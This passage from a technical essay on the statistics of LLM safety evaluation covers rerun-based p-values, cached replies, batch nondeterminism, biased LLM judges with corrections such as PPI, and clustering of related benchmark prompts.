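Reruns can also serve as the draws themselves, as in the test that keeps the predecessor's recorded answers and reruns the predecessor in the new model's place. The ideal p-value is then the probability that another rerun would look at least as unsafe as the new model did. For a valid Monte Carlo p-value, the new model's run and the reruns must be exchangeable if the null hypothesis is true. The agreement guarantee also needs independent draws from one fixed distribution. In practice, this means that:

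1. every run uses the same prompts, settings and judge;
2. the reference model and the way its host runs it stay the same, and match the conditions of the new model's run;
3. every run uses fresh randomness and reuses no earlier answers.

Even perfect reruns include no item noise, because a model's true unsafe rate on each prompt is the same in every run. The test therefore shows whether the models differ on these prompts, not on the hazard in general. Suppose two models are equally unsafe over all possible prompts but differ on individual ones, with the noise in the first row of the table split equally between the two models. A rerun test at the 5% level would then flag the new model about 11% of the time. With 25 answers per prompt, this rises to 23%, because averaging more answers reduces the noise from the draws but not the item noise.

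### Copies instead of new draws

Stored replies, like those Anand found, can ruin a test that uses reruns as draws. If all 3,999 reruns are copies of a single run, an unchanged category gets the smallest possible p-value whenever the new model looks worse than that run. This happens nearly half the time, so there could be almost 100 false alarms among 200 unchanged categories. Even if the 3,999 reruns are copies of 99 different runs, the analyst should expect two false alarms instead of 0.05 at Bonferroni's threshold.

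Reusing a random seed can cause the same problem. If a script resets the seed to the same value at the start of each run, the runs may be nearly identical. Using one seed for all the prompts within a run causes a different problem, because answers to different prompts may then vary together. Wang points out that the variance formula no longer holds in that case. Giving every answer its own seed avoids both problems.

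Drawing at random from a stored collection of answers, as Gao and colleagues did, works well if the collection is large. The collection's unsafe rate differs from the model's true rate, and this error is the same in every draw, so more draws can't remove it. With 15,000 stored answers per prompt, the error is about 2% as large as the noise in a run with five answers per prompt. With 20 stored answers, it is half as large as that noise, and a test at Bonferroni's threshold would have a false-alarm rate of about 0.0012, nearly five times the intended 0.00025.

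### Draws from a slightly different model

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

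The cause is that computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes that order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. With software that keeps the order fixed for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

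Results can also depend on the hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature 0 with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on a set of 30 mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. With 32-bit numbers, its accuracy did not vary. When they instead sampled answers randomly and averaged 64 per problem, the standard deviation was below one point in both formats and not consistently larger with 16 bits.

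Sampling doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the other prompts in a batch shift a model's next-token probabilities, mainly those between 0.1 and 0.9. Draws made under different server loads therefore come from slightly different distributions.

These shifts rarely change a safety grade. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) found that changing the batch conditions changed 0.51% of safety labels in three small models. A manual review of 63 candidates found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which reduces the estimate to about 0.16%, or less than one answer in 250. Across 15 models, the rate of changed labels ranged from zero to 2.39%. At the highest rate, six of a category's 250 answers would change. If all six changed in the same direction, the unsafe rate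 would move by 2.4 points, about twice the standard deviation of a single run in the example. But in the 15-model study, 159 changes were towards refusal and 81 towards compliance, so many would cancel out.

Teams that host their own models can remove the batch effect by using a batch-invariant mode. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed, 22 changed again under standard software and none did in the batch-invariant mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for SGLang, another popular server program. But a fully deterministic model at temperature 0 gives the same answers in every rerun, so reruns can't produce a null distribution. To get one, the analyst needs a temperature above 0 and a new seed for each answer.

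An unannounced change to a hosted model can cause much larger errors than rounding. Suppose the predecessor gave unsafe answers 4% of the time at release, but the host then tightened a filter, halving this rate before the reruns. Suppose the new model gives unsafe answers 4% of the time in every category, so it is no worse than the predecessor was at release. If answers are independent, an ideal p-value at or below 0.00025 requires at least 15 unsafe answers out of 250, and the new model reaches this in 7.9% of categories. The suite would produce about 16 false alarms, and adding draws would not reduce them. A change that raised the predecessor's unsafe rate would instead hide real regressions.

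### Checks on the draws

Most of these problems leave traces that an evaluator can look for.

1. Log the response identifier, exact model version, time and seed of every call. Repeated identifiers reveal stored replies, and were how Anand found them. Repeated text is weaker evidence, because short refusals can recur naturally. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) did find 100 different texts in every set of 100 samples.
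2. Compare the variance of a category's score between runs with the average variance within prompts divided by NK. The two should agree. A much lower variance between runs suggests copies, and a much higher one suggests shared seeds or a change that affected whole runs. With only a few runs, the estimate for one category is very imprecise, so it is better to average the comparison over all 200.
3. Make one extra run of the predecessor alongside the new model's run and analyse it as if it were a new model. At the earlier estimate, this costs $50. A 5% test should flag about ten categories, and 17 or more would occur only 2.4% of the time if the categories are independent. Anand made a similar comparison between samples from identical systems and found a false-positive rate of 2.5%.
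4. Mix the requests for the new model's run and the reruns in random order, so that server load and changes over time affect them alike. Repeat a fixed set of prompts at the start and end, and test whether the answers have changed. Anand warns that the same model name can refer to different versions on different services.
5. Run the same prompts alone and at the batch size used in deployment, together with ordinary questions as a control, and check every changed safety label by hand. This is the core of Kadadekar's protocol.

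If a check fails and the team can't fix the cause, flipping the recorded grades is safer than using reruns. The coin tosses that decide the flips happen in the analyst's own software, where caching and server load can't affect them. The recorded grades must still be interchangeable between the models, though. If stored replies gave the old model five copies of one answer per prompt while the new model gave five separate answers, the new model would look slightly worse on many prompts and much better on a few. The same pattern gave the sign-flip test a 21% false-alarm rate in the earlier example.

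## Random and biased graders

Whether an analyst flips recorded grades or reruns a model, the grades come from a judge that makes mistakes. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of unsafe answers that it marks unsafe. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe answers that it wrongly marks unsafe. If a model's true unsafe rate is θ, the average share of its answers marked unsafe is, as in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026),

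judged rate = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × θ.

### Errors that fall equally on both models

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 for both models. The constant FPR term cancels when we subtract one judged rate from the other, which leaves 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 times the true difference.

The sign-flip test remains valid even if the judge's rule is random, as long as the judge applies the same rule to both models' answers. If the answers are interchangeable on every prompt, the grades are then interchangeable too.

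The judge's errors reduce the test's power. In the earlier example, a test with perfect grades and 250 answers per model had a 60% chance of detecting a rise in the unsafe rate from 4% to 8%. With this judge, the rates appear to be 8.4% and 11.8%, and the chance falls to about 35%. Raising it back to 60% takes about 560 answers per model. Most of the loss comes from the false positives. With a judge that missed 10% of unsafe answers but never flagged a safe one, the power would be 56%.

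### Errors that fall more on one model

Suppose both models are unsafe 2% of the time and the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers from either, but it wrongly flags 5% of the old model's safe answers and 7% of the new model's. The judged unsafe rates are then 6.7% for the old model and 8.7% for the new one. If the judge had the same error rates for both models, a gap that large would mean that the new model's true unsafe rate was more than double the old model's.

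The null hypothesis that matters is that the new model is no more unsafe, but the test can only address the hypothesis that the judge flags the new model no more often. That second hypothesis is false, so collecting more data makes its rejection more certain. The table assumes that answers are independent and that the bias is the same in all 200 categories.

| Answers per model in each category | Chance of a false alarm at the 5% level | Expected false alarms in 200 categories |
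|---|---|---|
| 250 | 21% | 41 |
| 1,250 | 58% | 116 |
| 2,500 | 83% | 166 |

More simulated draws only bring each p-value closer to the ideal p-value for the wrong hypothesis. Multiple-testing corrections don't help much. With 250 answers, Bonferroni at the 5% level would more likely than not raise at least one false alarm. With 2,500 answers, BH would flag about 160 categories, and every flag would be false.

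Hiding the models' names from the judge does not prevent this kind of bias, because the models may write differently. Arawjo simulated a judge that gives higher scores to longer text and used it to compare two versions of a writing tool on 60 items. The version with shorter output was truly better by 1.5 points out of 25, but the judge scored it 0.08 points lower. In a safety suite, a bias like this could just as easily hide a real regression as produce a false one.

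### Solving for the true rate

If we know the judge's error rates, we can solve the first equation for θ:

θ = (judged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. With each model's own FPR, it gives 2% for both models in the example. People have to label some answers by hand to estimate the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval and an adaptive method for choosing which labels to collect to shorten it.

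*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that we can calibrate the judge once and reuse the result for every model only if the judge has the same error rates on all of them. If we apply the old model's FPR of 5% to the new model, we get an unsafe rate of 4.3% instead of 2%, so the corrected rate is still biased. The estimate is also unstable when TPR and FPR are close. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.4, we divide by their difference, 0.2, which multiplies any error in the judged rate by five.

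### Certifying a model against a limit

Certification compares one model with a fixed limit, so even a grader error that is the same for all models no longer cancels out. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose a test for this case in *Noisy but Valid*. The null hypothesis is that the model's true unsafe rate is at or above the limit L, and rejecting this hypothesis certifies the model.

1. People label a small set of answers, of which n₁ turn out to be unsafe and n₀ safe. The judge grades the same answers, which gives estimates of TPR and FPR.
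2. The analyst converts the limit into the judged rate of a model exactly at the limit, L′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L.
3. The judge grades a larger, separate set of n answers.
4. The analyst certifies the model if the judged rate in the larger set is below a cutoff c.

At the 5% level, the cutoff is

c = L′ − 1.645 × √( L′(1 − L′)/n + L² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − L)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ ).

The first term under the root is the sampling variance of the judged rate. The other two are the variances that errors in the estimated TPR and FPR add to L′. With few human labels, these two terms are large, which lowers the cutoff and makes the test harder to pass.

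Feng and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, repeating each setting 1,000 times. False certifications stayed within the 5% level. The method had more power than the 100 human labels alone when the judge was good and less when it was poor. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.5, the 10,000 judged answers did not help. An "oracle" version given the judge's true error rates always did better, so estimating those rates accounts for much of the loss in performance.

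The results were similar on three real datasets. In two, small language models classified comments as toxic or hateful, and a larger model judged whether the classifications were right. The third, SafeRLHF, consists of answers from Alpaca-7B with human safety labels.

These settings are far from a safety limit of 2%. Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when the judge beats the human labels alone, assuming random labels and very many judged answers. For a limit of 25%, a true rate of 15% and a TPR of 0.9, the judge's FPR must be below about 8%. For a limit of 2% and a true rate of 1%, it must be below about 0.45%.

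### One category at a 2% limit

Take a category with a limit of 2%, 250 judged answers, and 20 unsafe and 80 safe human labels. Suppose the estimates are a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05. Then L′ = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.067. The three variances are 0.000250 for the judged answers, 0.000002 for the TPR and 0.000570 for the FPR. The cutoff is

c = 0.067 − 1.645 × √0.000822 ≈ 0.020.

The judge marks about 5% of safe answers as unsafe. A perfectly safe model would therefore have about 12 or 13 of its 250 answers flagged, but certification allows at most four. Such a model would be certified less than 0.5% of the time.

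Neither better calibration nor more judged answers would fix this on its own. Even if the team knew both error rates exactly, the cutoff would be 4.1%, and a perfectly safe model would pass only 29% of the time. With unlimited judged answers, the team would still need about 1,000 safe human labels for an 80% chance of certifying a perfectly safe model.

Without the judge, people could do the job with far fewer labels. If they read 149 independent answers and find none unsafe, an exact binomial test rejects an unsafe rate of 2% or more at the 5% level, because 0.98^149 is just under 0.05. For rare failures, then, certification takes more labels with the judge than without it.

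### Is the guarantee a finite-sample one?

Feng and colleagues prove an asymptotic guarantee, although they describe it as a finite-sample one. Their theorem bounds the probability of a false certification by the chosen level plus a remainder of order 1/√n + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀, with no stated constant. The bound approaches the chosen level of 5% as the samples grow, but for the category above, the three fractions add up to 0.40, eight times that level.

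The false-certification rate can exceed 5% in samples of ordinary size. Suppose a judge never flags safe answers and catches 90% of unsafe ones. The limit on the unsafe-answer rate is 25%, and the data include 20 answers that humans labelled unsafe and 10,000 judged answers. With probability 0.9^20, or 12%, the judge catches all 20 labelled answers. In that case the estimated true positive rate is 1 and its estimated variance is zero, so the cutoff is 24.3%. A model exactly at the limit has a judged rate of about 22.5% and is almost certain to be certified. The false-certification rate is therefore at least 12%.

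Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the normal approximation may be imprecise when calibration sets are extremely small or failures are rare, and they suggest exact Clopper-Pearson bounds. In the 2% example, we can split the 5% error into 1% for a lower bound on TPR, 2% for a lower bound on FPR and 2% for the judged rate. The result is valid at any sample size if the labels are independent, but it allows at most one flagged answer in 250 instead of four.

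The 5% is also an average over calibration sets. In one of Feng and colleagues' cases, a classifier was wrong on 41% of posts and the limit was 30%. The 25 human labels happened to give an FPR estimate of 53%, which raised the shifted limit to 67%. The judged rate was 45%, so the test certified the classifier. A team that kept using that calibration set would probably keep making the same mistake.

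### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), introduced in *Science* in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating TPR and FPR. People label a random sample of each model's answers, and the judge grades those and many more. The estimate of the unsafe rate is

human rate in the sample + λ × (judged rate in the rest − judged rate in the sample).

Suppose people find two unsafe answers in a sample of 100, and the judge flags nine of the same 100 and 8.7% of the rest. If the judge's weight, λ, is 1, the estimate is 2% + (8.7% − 9%) = 1.7%. The judge's bias affects both judged rates equally and cancels. The analyst doesn't have to know what causes the bias, but the people must choose the answers at random and label each model separately. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance, so a useless judge gets a weight near zero.

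In the writing-tool simulation, PPI recovered a gain of 1.43 points using 15 human labels per version, while the judge's scores alone had shown no gain. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, PPI usually had more power than their own test, especially with poor judges. They prefer their test because it shows how the judge errs.

How much the judge adds depends on ρ, the correlation between its grades and the human ones. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that a corrected sample is worth as

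N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N)),

where N_lab of the N answers have human labels. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using a judge below 0.2. For pass/fail grades, ρ² depends heavily on how common unsafe answers are. The table uses the judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, with 30 human labels among 250 answers.

| True unsafe rate | ρ² | Human labels that the 30 are worth |
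|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 | 78 |
| 8% | 0.51 | 55 |
| 4% | 0.36 | 44 |
| 2% | 0.23 | 37 |

The same judge is valuable in a category where a quarter of the answers are unsafe and nearly worthless where 2% are.

Rare failures can also invalidate the test. If people label 100 randomly chosen answers and the true unsafe rate is 2%, they find no unsafe answers 13% of the time. In the version of PPI++ that Feng and colleagues use, λ, the estimate and its standard error are then all zero. The test certifies the model at any limit above zero, so at a 2% limit the false-certification rate is at least 13%, a problem that an exact test doesn't have.

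### High agreement with humans is not enough

Researchers often check a judge by measuring how well it agrees with people, and if agreement is high, they run ordinary tests on its grades. In the example with rates of 6.7% and 8.7%, the judge agrees with people on 95% of one model's answers and 93% of the other's, but the tests still produce four times the intended number of false alarms.

Arawjo tested the practice with simulations for *evalstats*, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. Each simulation drew "human" scores for groups with no true difference and then added judge errors, including random noise, a shift equal for all groups and a shift that differed between groups. The shifts were up to 0.3 standard deviations of the human scores. There were 2,046 such scenarios for each of nine common tests, with 200 simulated datasets per scenario.

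At the 5% level, tests on the raw judge scores gave false positives 15% to 17% of the time on average, depending on the test. With PPI, the averages were 4.4% to 5.3%. The highest PPI rate in any single scenario was 12.5%, but this estimate is rough because it comes from only 200 datasets.

Arawjo also used real grades from several LLM judges, and the averages were 57% to 97% without correction and 4.3% to 5.9% with it. The uncorrected averages are so high partly because a different judge graded each group, a harsher setup than most evaluations use.

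On scores from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on standard measures such as weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The false positive rate returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. On continuous scores, the false positive rate rose steadily with the correlation between judge and human.

The simulations varied the judge's noise while holding its bias fixed, so they don't show that better judges are worse. Less noise raises agreement, but it also makes the fixed bias easier for a test to detect. At the very top of a five-point scale the risk disappears, probably because rounding the scores removes a small bias when there is almost no noise.

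This peak doesn't appear with pass/fail grades, where higher agreement did reduce false positives. But in one setting the false positive rate was still about 37% at a kappa of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. The main binary simulations also used an unsafe rate of about 50%, so they are weak evidence of how PPI performs when that rate is 2%.

One demonstration used 860 real essays by students learning English, on four topics. On 30 essays per topic, a panel of six LLM judges agreed with trained raters with a weighted kappa of 0.66. A test on the panel's scores found a difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.00019), but the raters' scores for all 860 essays gave p = 0.47. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) gave p = 0.31. Across 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test rejected the null hypothesis 5.0% of the time.

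### Labels for 200 categories

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and sets 15 as the minimum. With 200 categories and two models, 30 labels per condition adds up to 12,000, which is enough to run the software but not to find most regressions. Even with unlimited judged answers, PPI needs about 135 human labels per model in each category to detect a rise from 4% to 8% with the original 60% power. That is 54,000 labels in total, compared with 100,000 to label the whole suite by hand.

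Arawjo checked PPI with familywise corrections for up to ten conditions, or 45 pairwise comparisons, and the error rates stayed controlled. Correcting for 200 categories is harder because Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00025 lies much further into the tail, where a p-value based on 30 labels is less reliable.

A team could use fewer labels by estimating one FPR per model for the whole suite. With 1,000 safe labels per model, spread over all categories, the estimated gap between the two models' FPRs has a standard error of about one percentage point. Using a single FPR assumes that the judge is equally strict across categories, such as medical advice and weapons, which the team would have to check.

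Sharing the calibration also makes the tests dependent, because any error in the estimated gap shifts all 200 categories the same way. Suppose the analyst subtracts the estimated gap and widens every standard error to allow for its uncertainty. Each test is then valid, and the expected number of false alarms is still ten. But the expected number is about seven if the calibration is accurate, and either about 36 or fewer than one if it is off by two standard errors, depending on the direction. With 2,500 answers per model in each category, the same calibration error would raise the 36 to nearly 100. Holm still limits the FWER, but BH's guarantee depends on the form of the dependence, which a later section covers.

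For rare failures, it is cheaper to have people check every answer the judge flags, without telling them which model wrote it. In the biased example, they would check about 7,700 answers across the suite. This removes the false positives and the bias, leaving a confirmed unsafe rate of 1.8% for both models. The power to detect a rise from 4% to 8% is also higher, at 56% instead of 35%.

Checking the flagged answers does not reveal the unsafe ones that the judge missed. If 2% of each model's answers are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of one model's unsafe answers and 70% of the other's, a bias of 0.4 percentage points remains. Measuring the TPR directly is slow, because people would have to read about 470 unflagged answers to find one that the judge had missed. A team can instead use known unsafe answers from older models, if the judge is as likely to catch those as the unsafe answers from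 the models being tested.

If the judge catches 18 of 20 such answers, an exact bound puts its TPR above 0.64 with 99% confidence. A model with an unsafe rate of 2% would then have a confirmed rate of at least 1.28%, so the chance of finding no confirmed unsafe answers among 250 independent ones is below 4%. The team can therefore certify the category at the 5% level if people reject every flag, which was impossible before. A perfectly safe model always passes, but people have to read about 13 flagged answers.

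## Related items within one test

Even if every grade is correct, a test can give the wrong p-value when it treats related prompts as independent. Benchmark authors often write prompts in families by filling one template with different details, paraphrasing the same request, or taking several questions from one document. If a model complies with one prompt in a family, it will probably comply with the others.

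This problem arises when two models differ from prompt to prompt but are equally unsafe on average. For example, retraining might make a model more willing to answer requests framed as fiction and less willing to answer those framed as homework. If a category has five fictional prompts, all five differences will probably count against the new model. The ordinary sign-flip test flips each prompt's sign independently, so it gives this pattern a probability of 1/32. If the five differences always have the same sign and either sign was equally likely, the true probability is 1/2. Models that behave identically don't cause this problem, because their answers to different prompts are separate random draws.

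### The design effect

Statisticians call each family of related prompts a cluster. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance that lies between clusters. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies this definition to paired differences, which a sign-flip test uses. If ρ is 0, the differences within a cluster are no more alike than any others, and if ρ is 1, all prompts in a cluster give the same difference.

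Suppose a category has N prompts in clusters of k, and each difference has variance σ². The sum of the differences in one cluster has variance kσ² from the individual prompts plus k(k − 1)ρσ² from the correlations between them. Adding up the N/k clusters and dividing by N² gives

variance of the mean difference = (σ²/N) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The factor 1 + (k − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective number of independent prompts. With 50 prompts in ten clusters of five and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the 50 prompts give about as much information as 17 independent ones. Adding more paraphrases to each cluster would hardly help, because the effective number for ten clusters with ρ = 0.5 cannot exceed 10/0.5 = 20.

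Collecting more answers per prompt increases ρ because it averages out the random variation between answers, which is independent from prompt to prompt and dilutes the correlation. In the earlier example, with standard errors of 1.1 points from items and 1.8 from answers, ρ can be at most 0.29 with five answers per prompt and at most 0.67 with 25.

### The error is worst for small p-values

In the example with a design effect of 3, the sign-flip draws have only a third of the correct variance. A result that appears to be 1.645 standard errors above zero is actually 1.645/√3 = 0.95 standard errors above it. By the normal approximation, a nominal 5% test then has a false-alarm rate of 17%. At Bonferroni's threshold of 0.00025, the apparent cutoff of 3.48 standard errors is actually 2.01, and the false-alarm rate is 2.2%, about 90 times too high.

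The table gives the same calculation for other values of ρ, still with ten clusters of five.

| ρ | Effective prompts | False alarms at nominal 5% | False alarms at nominal 0.025% | How many times too often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5% | 0.025% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 8% | 0.16% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 11% | 0.47% | 19 |
| 0.5 | 17 | 17% | 2.2% | 90 |
| 1 | 10 | 23% | 6.0% | 240 |

Corrections for multiple testing set their rejection thresholds in this tail. With ρ = 0.5 and 200 unchanged categories, Bonferroni would make about 4.4 false rejections on average instead of 0.05. If the categories are independent, the FWER is about 99%. Holm and BH do no better, because they reject everything that Bonferroni rejects. Adding draws doesn't help, just as it doesn't help with a biased judge.

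Geneticists have met the same problem in studies that measure many cells from each person. Zimmerman, Espeland and Langefeld (2021), in *A practical solution to pseudoreplication bias in single-cell studies*, simulated data with no difference between two groups of ten people. At the 5% level, one common model that treated the cells as independent gave false alarms 35% of the time with 50 cells per person and 71% of the time with 500. When the model allowed each person to have a different average, the rate was about 6% in both cases.

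### How related benchmark prompts are

Safety benchmarks contain many near-copies. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that only about 11% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were unique at a similarity threshold of 0.85, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, found only 162 effectively different queries among its own 200 harm queries. All the redundant queries came from one source, whose 66 queries fell into 28 groups.

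Similar wording suggests that items are related, but ρ depends on their results. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports a correlation of about 0.74 between variants of the same template in GSM-Symbolic, which turns each mathematics problem into a template with many variants. Across random selections of 100 problems, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

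Even a small ρ matters when clusters are large. For SWE-bench Verified, where the clusters are software repositories, Qiu's typical estimate of ρ was 0.037, but taking 40 tasks from two repositories still raised the standard deviation by about 25% compared with 40 random tasks. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, ρ is much higher, averaging 0.90. Each rule is used to build about 45 questions, so the design effect is about 40, and the benchmark's thousands of questions carry only as much information as about 130 independent ones.

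These correlations are for one model's score. Comparing two models cancels the difficulty they share, so ρ is probably lower for a comparison. The 0.5 in the example is an assumption. A safety team can estimate ρ from its own paired differences, but the ten clusters in one category give only a very rough estimate, so it is better to pool the estimate over all 200 clusters.

*Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) was an early attempt to test for dependence between prompts. It used four benchmarks, each with 8 to 14 models and 1,005 to 1,221 prompts. For every pair of prompts, the researchers measured how similar the models' results were. They then shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which preserves the model's average score, and checked whether the real similarities were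 higher than those in the shuffled results.

On the three benchmarks with right or wrong answers, 16 of 27 permutation tests gave p-values below 0.003, and the other 11 gave p-values above 0.5. Three of those 11 could not have detected anything, because they used the average share of models that got the same result on two prompts, which shuffling leaves unchanged. Reweighting the prompts to allow for their similarity moved some models by as many as five places in the rankings.

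However, the low p-values are only weak evidence of clusters. Shuffling also removes differences in difficulty between questions, so a benchmark of unrelated questions would also give low p-values if most models found the same ones hard. Ailem and colleagues found a clear link between similar prompts and similar results only for news summaries. On one reasoning benchmark, the results were related to people's explanations of why a model had failed, but not to the wording of the prompts.

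Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. Four of their 15 prompt sets come from Garak, a tool that scans models for security weaknesses. They first converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how strongly the embeddings clustered. A score of 0.5 means randomly spread and 1 means strongly clustered. All 15 sets scored above 0.6, and the Garak sets scored between 0.73 and 0.88. Texts on one subject rarely spread evenly, so a score slightly above 0.6 doesn't show much.

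In their second step, they tested whether related prompts give related results. They fitted a model that groups prompts by embedding, gives each group a single success rate, and treats the number of groups as unknown. They ran it on the four Garak sets, which have 36 to 64 prompts each, with 25 answers per prompt from two small language models. Grouping reduced the error in predicting results on held-out prompts by 4% to 73%. Each held-out set contained prompts from the same families as the rest, so this reduction shows that results on some prompts help predict results on related ones. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

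### Flipping whole clusters

The simplest remedy is to run the sign-flip test on clusters of prompts instead of individual prompts. Before seeing the results, the analyst groups the prompts into clusters by template, source document or original request. A coin toss for each cluster then determines whether to flip the sign of its total difference.

*Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) gives the conditions for tests of this kind. The clusters must be independent, and under the null hypothesis each cluster's differences must be as likely as the same differences with all signs reversed. The prompts within a cluster can be related in any way. Clusters that are too large are therefore safer than clusters that are too small, because putting unrelated prompts in one cluster reduces power, while splitting a family between two clusters raises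 the false alarm rate again.

Some loss of power is unavoidable because related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. A test with 60% power for 50 independent prompts has only about 29% power for 50 related prompts with a design effect of 3.

The smallest possible p-value is a bigger difficulty for a large suite. *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Kim and colleagues, 2021) recommends the method for as few as five clusters, but considers single tests at the usual levels. With ten clusters, as with ten differing prompts, the p-value can't be lower than 1/1024, or 0.00098. That is above Holm's first threshold, so Holm's method rejects nothing, however large the regressions are.

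BH compares the fourth-smallest p-value with 0.001, so it can reject four categories if all four are at the minimum, but it cannot reject only one, two or three. If only one hazard has become much worse, neither procedure can flag it.

More draws can't lower this minimum, so the suite needs more clusters. With 12 clusters, Holm can reject a single category if all 12 totals count against the new model. With 20 clusters whose totals are equally large, it can reject one even if two totals favor the new model. A team writing 50 prompts for a category should therefore use at least 20 separate sources, and preferably 50. Pooling draws across categories can also give smaller p-values, but with the weaker guarantees described earlier.

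### Standard errors and hierarchical models

Tests based on clustered standard errors have no minimum p-value. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a clustered standard error for paired comparisons. The analyst subtracts the overall mean from each difference, sums the results within each cluster, squares each sum, and adds the squares. The standard error is the square root of that total divided by N, the number of differences. For single-model scores on three benchmarks, the clustered standard error was 1.10 to 3.05 times the ordinary one.

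The formula needs many clusters, and Cai and colleagues cite forty as the conventional minimum. With ten equally large clusters and normally distributed totals, a test based on the normal distribution has a false-alarm rate of 7.7% instead of the nominal 5%. At a nominal 0.025%, the rate is 0.46%, about 18 times too high. That is much better than ignoring the clusters but still useless for Holm's method. Using the t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, and the matching variance estimate, would fix this if the totals were normally distributed, but they probably aren't when unsafe answers are rare.

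Resampling whole clusters, which Chandrahas's *evalci* library offers, has a similar weakness. In Qiu's experiment with ten templates, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. Qiu raised the coverage to between 93% and 98% on the clustered selections from GSM-Symbolic by estimating ρ from other questions and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect.

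A safety team could do the same with paired differences from earlier releases. But Qiu checked only 95% intervals, and errors in ρ matter more in the far tail. If the team assumes ρ = 0.5 and the true value is 0.7, its false-alarm rate at the Bonferroni threshold is about four times the intended rate.

Hierarchical models jointly estimate the variation between clusters and within them. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small benchmarks with clustered questions. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian hierarchical model gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size, while clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow. The comparison favored the Bayesian model because the simulated data came from the same model and prior distributions it assumed.

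Llewellyn and colleagues' model is less suitable for deciding whether a hazard has got worse in general. For one set of attacks, the ordinary interval for the success rate was 22% to 40%, and the model's was 24% to 28%. The model's interval is narrower because it describes the average over the clusters already in the benchmark and ignores how that average might differ with other clusters. The model also gives every cluster equal weight, which changes the quantity being estimated. Both hierarchical models produce intervals rather than p-values, so an analyst can't pass their results directly to Holm or BH.

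### Certifying with related prompts

Clustering also makes a test with no unsafe answers weaker evidence that a model is safe. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an unsafe model is more likely to produce such a result when the prompts are related. If a model gives unsafe answers 2% of the time, the chance of seeing none in 150 independent answers is about 5%. If the answers instead come from 30 clusters of five, with ρ = 0.5 and each cluster's unsafe rate following a beta distribution, the chance is 25%.

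Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size directly into the binomial formula. Here that would mean 50 answers and a 36% chance that none is unsafe, which is too pessimistic. With the beta distribution, certifying the category at the 5% level takes 66 clusters, or 330 answers with none unsafe, compared with 149 if the answers were independent. An outside reader can rarely make this adjustment, because none of the nine safety disclosures from AI developers that Kaur reviewed reports how strongly its results depend on one another.

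## Dependence between tests

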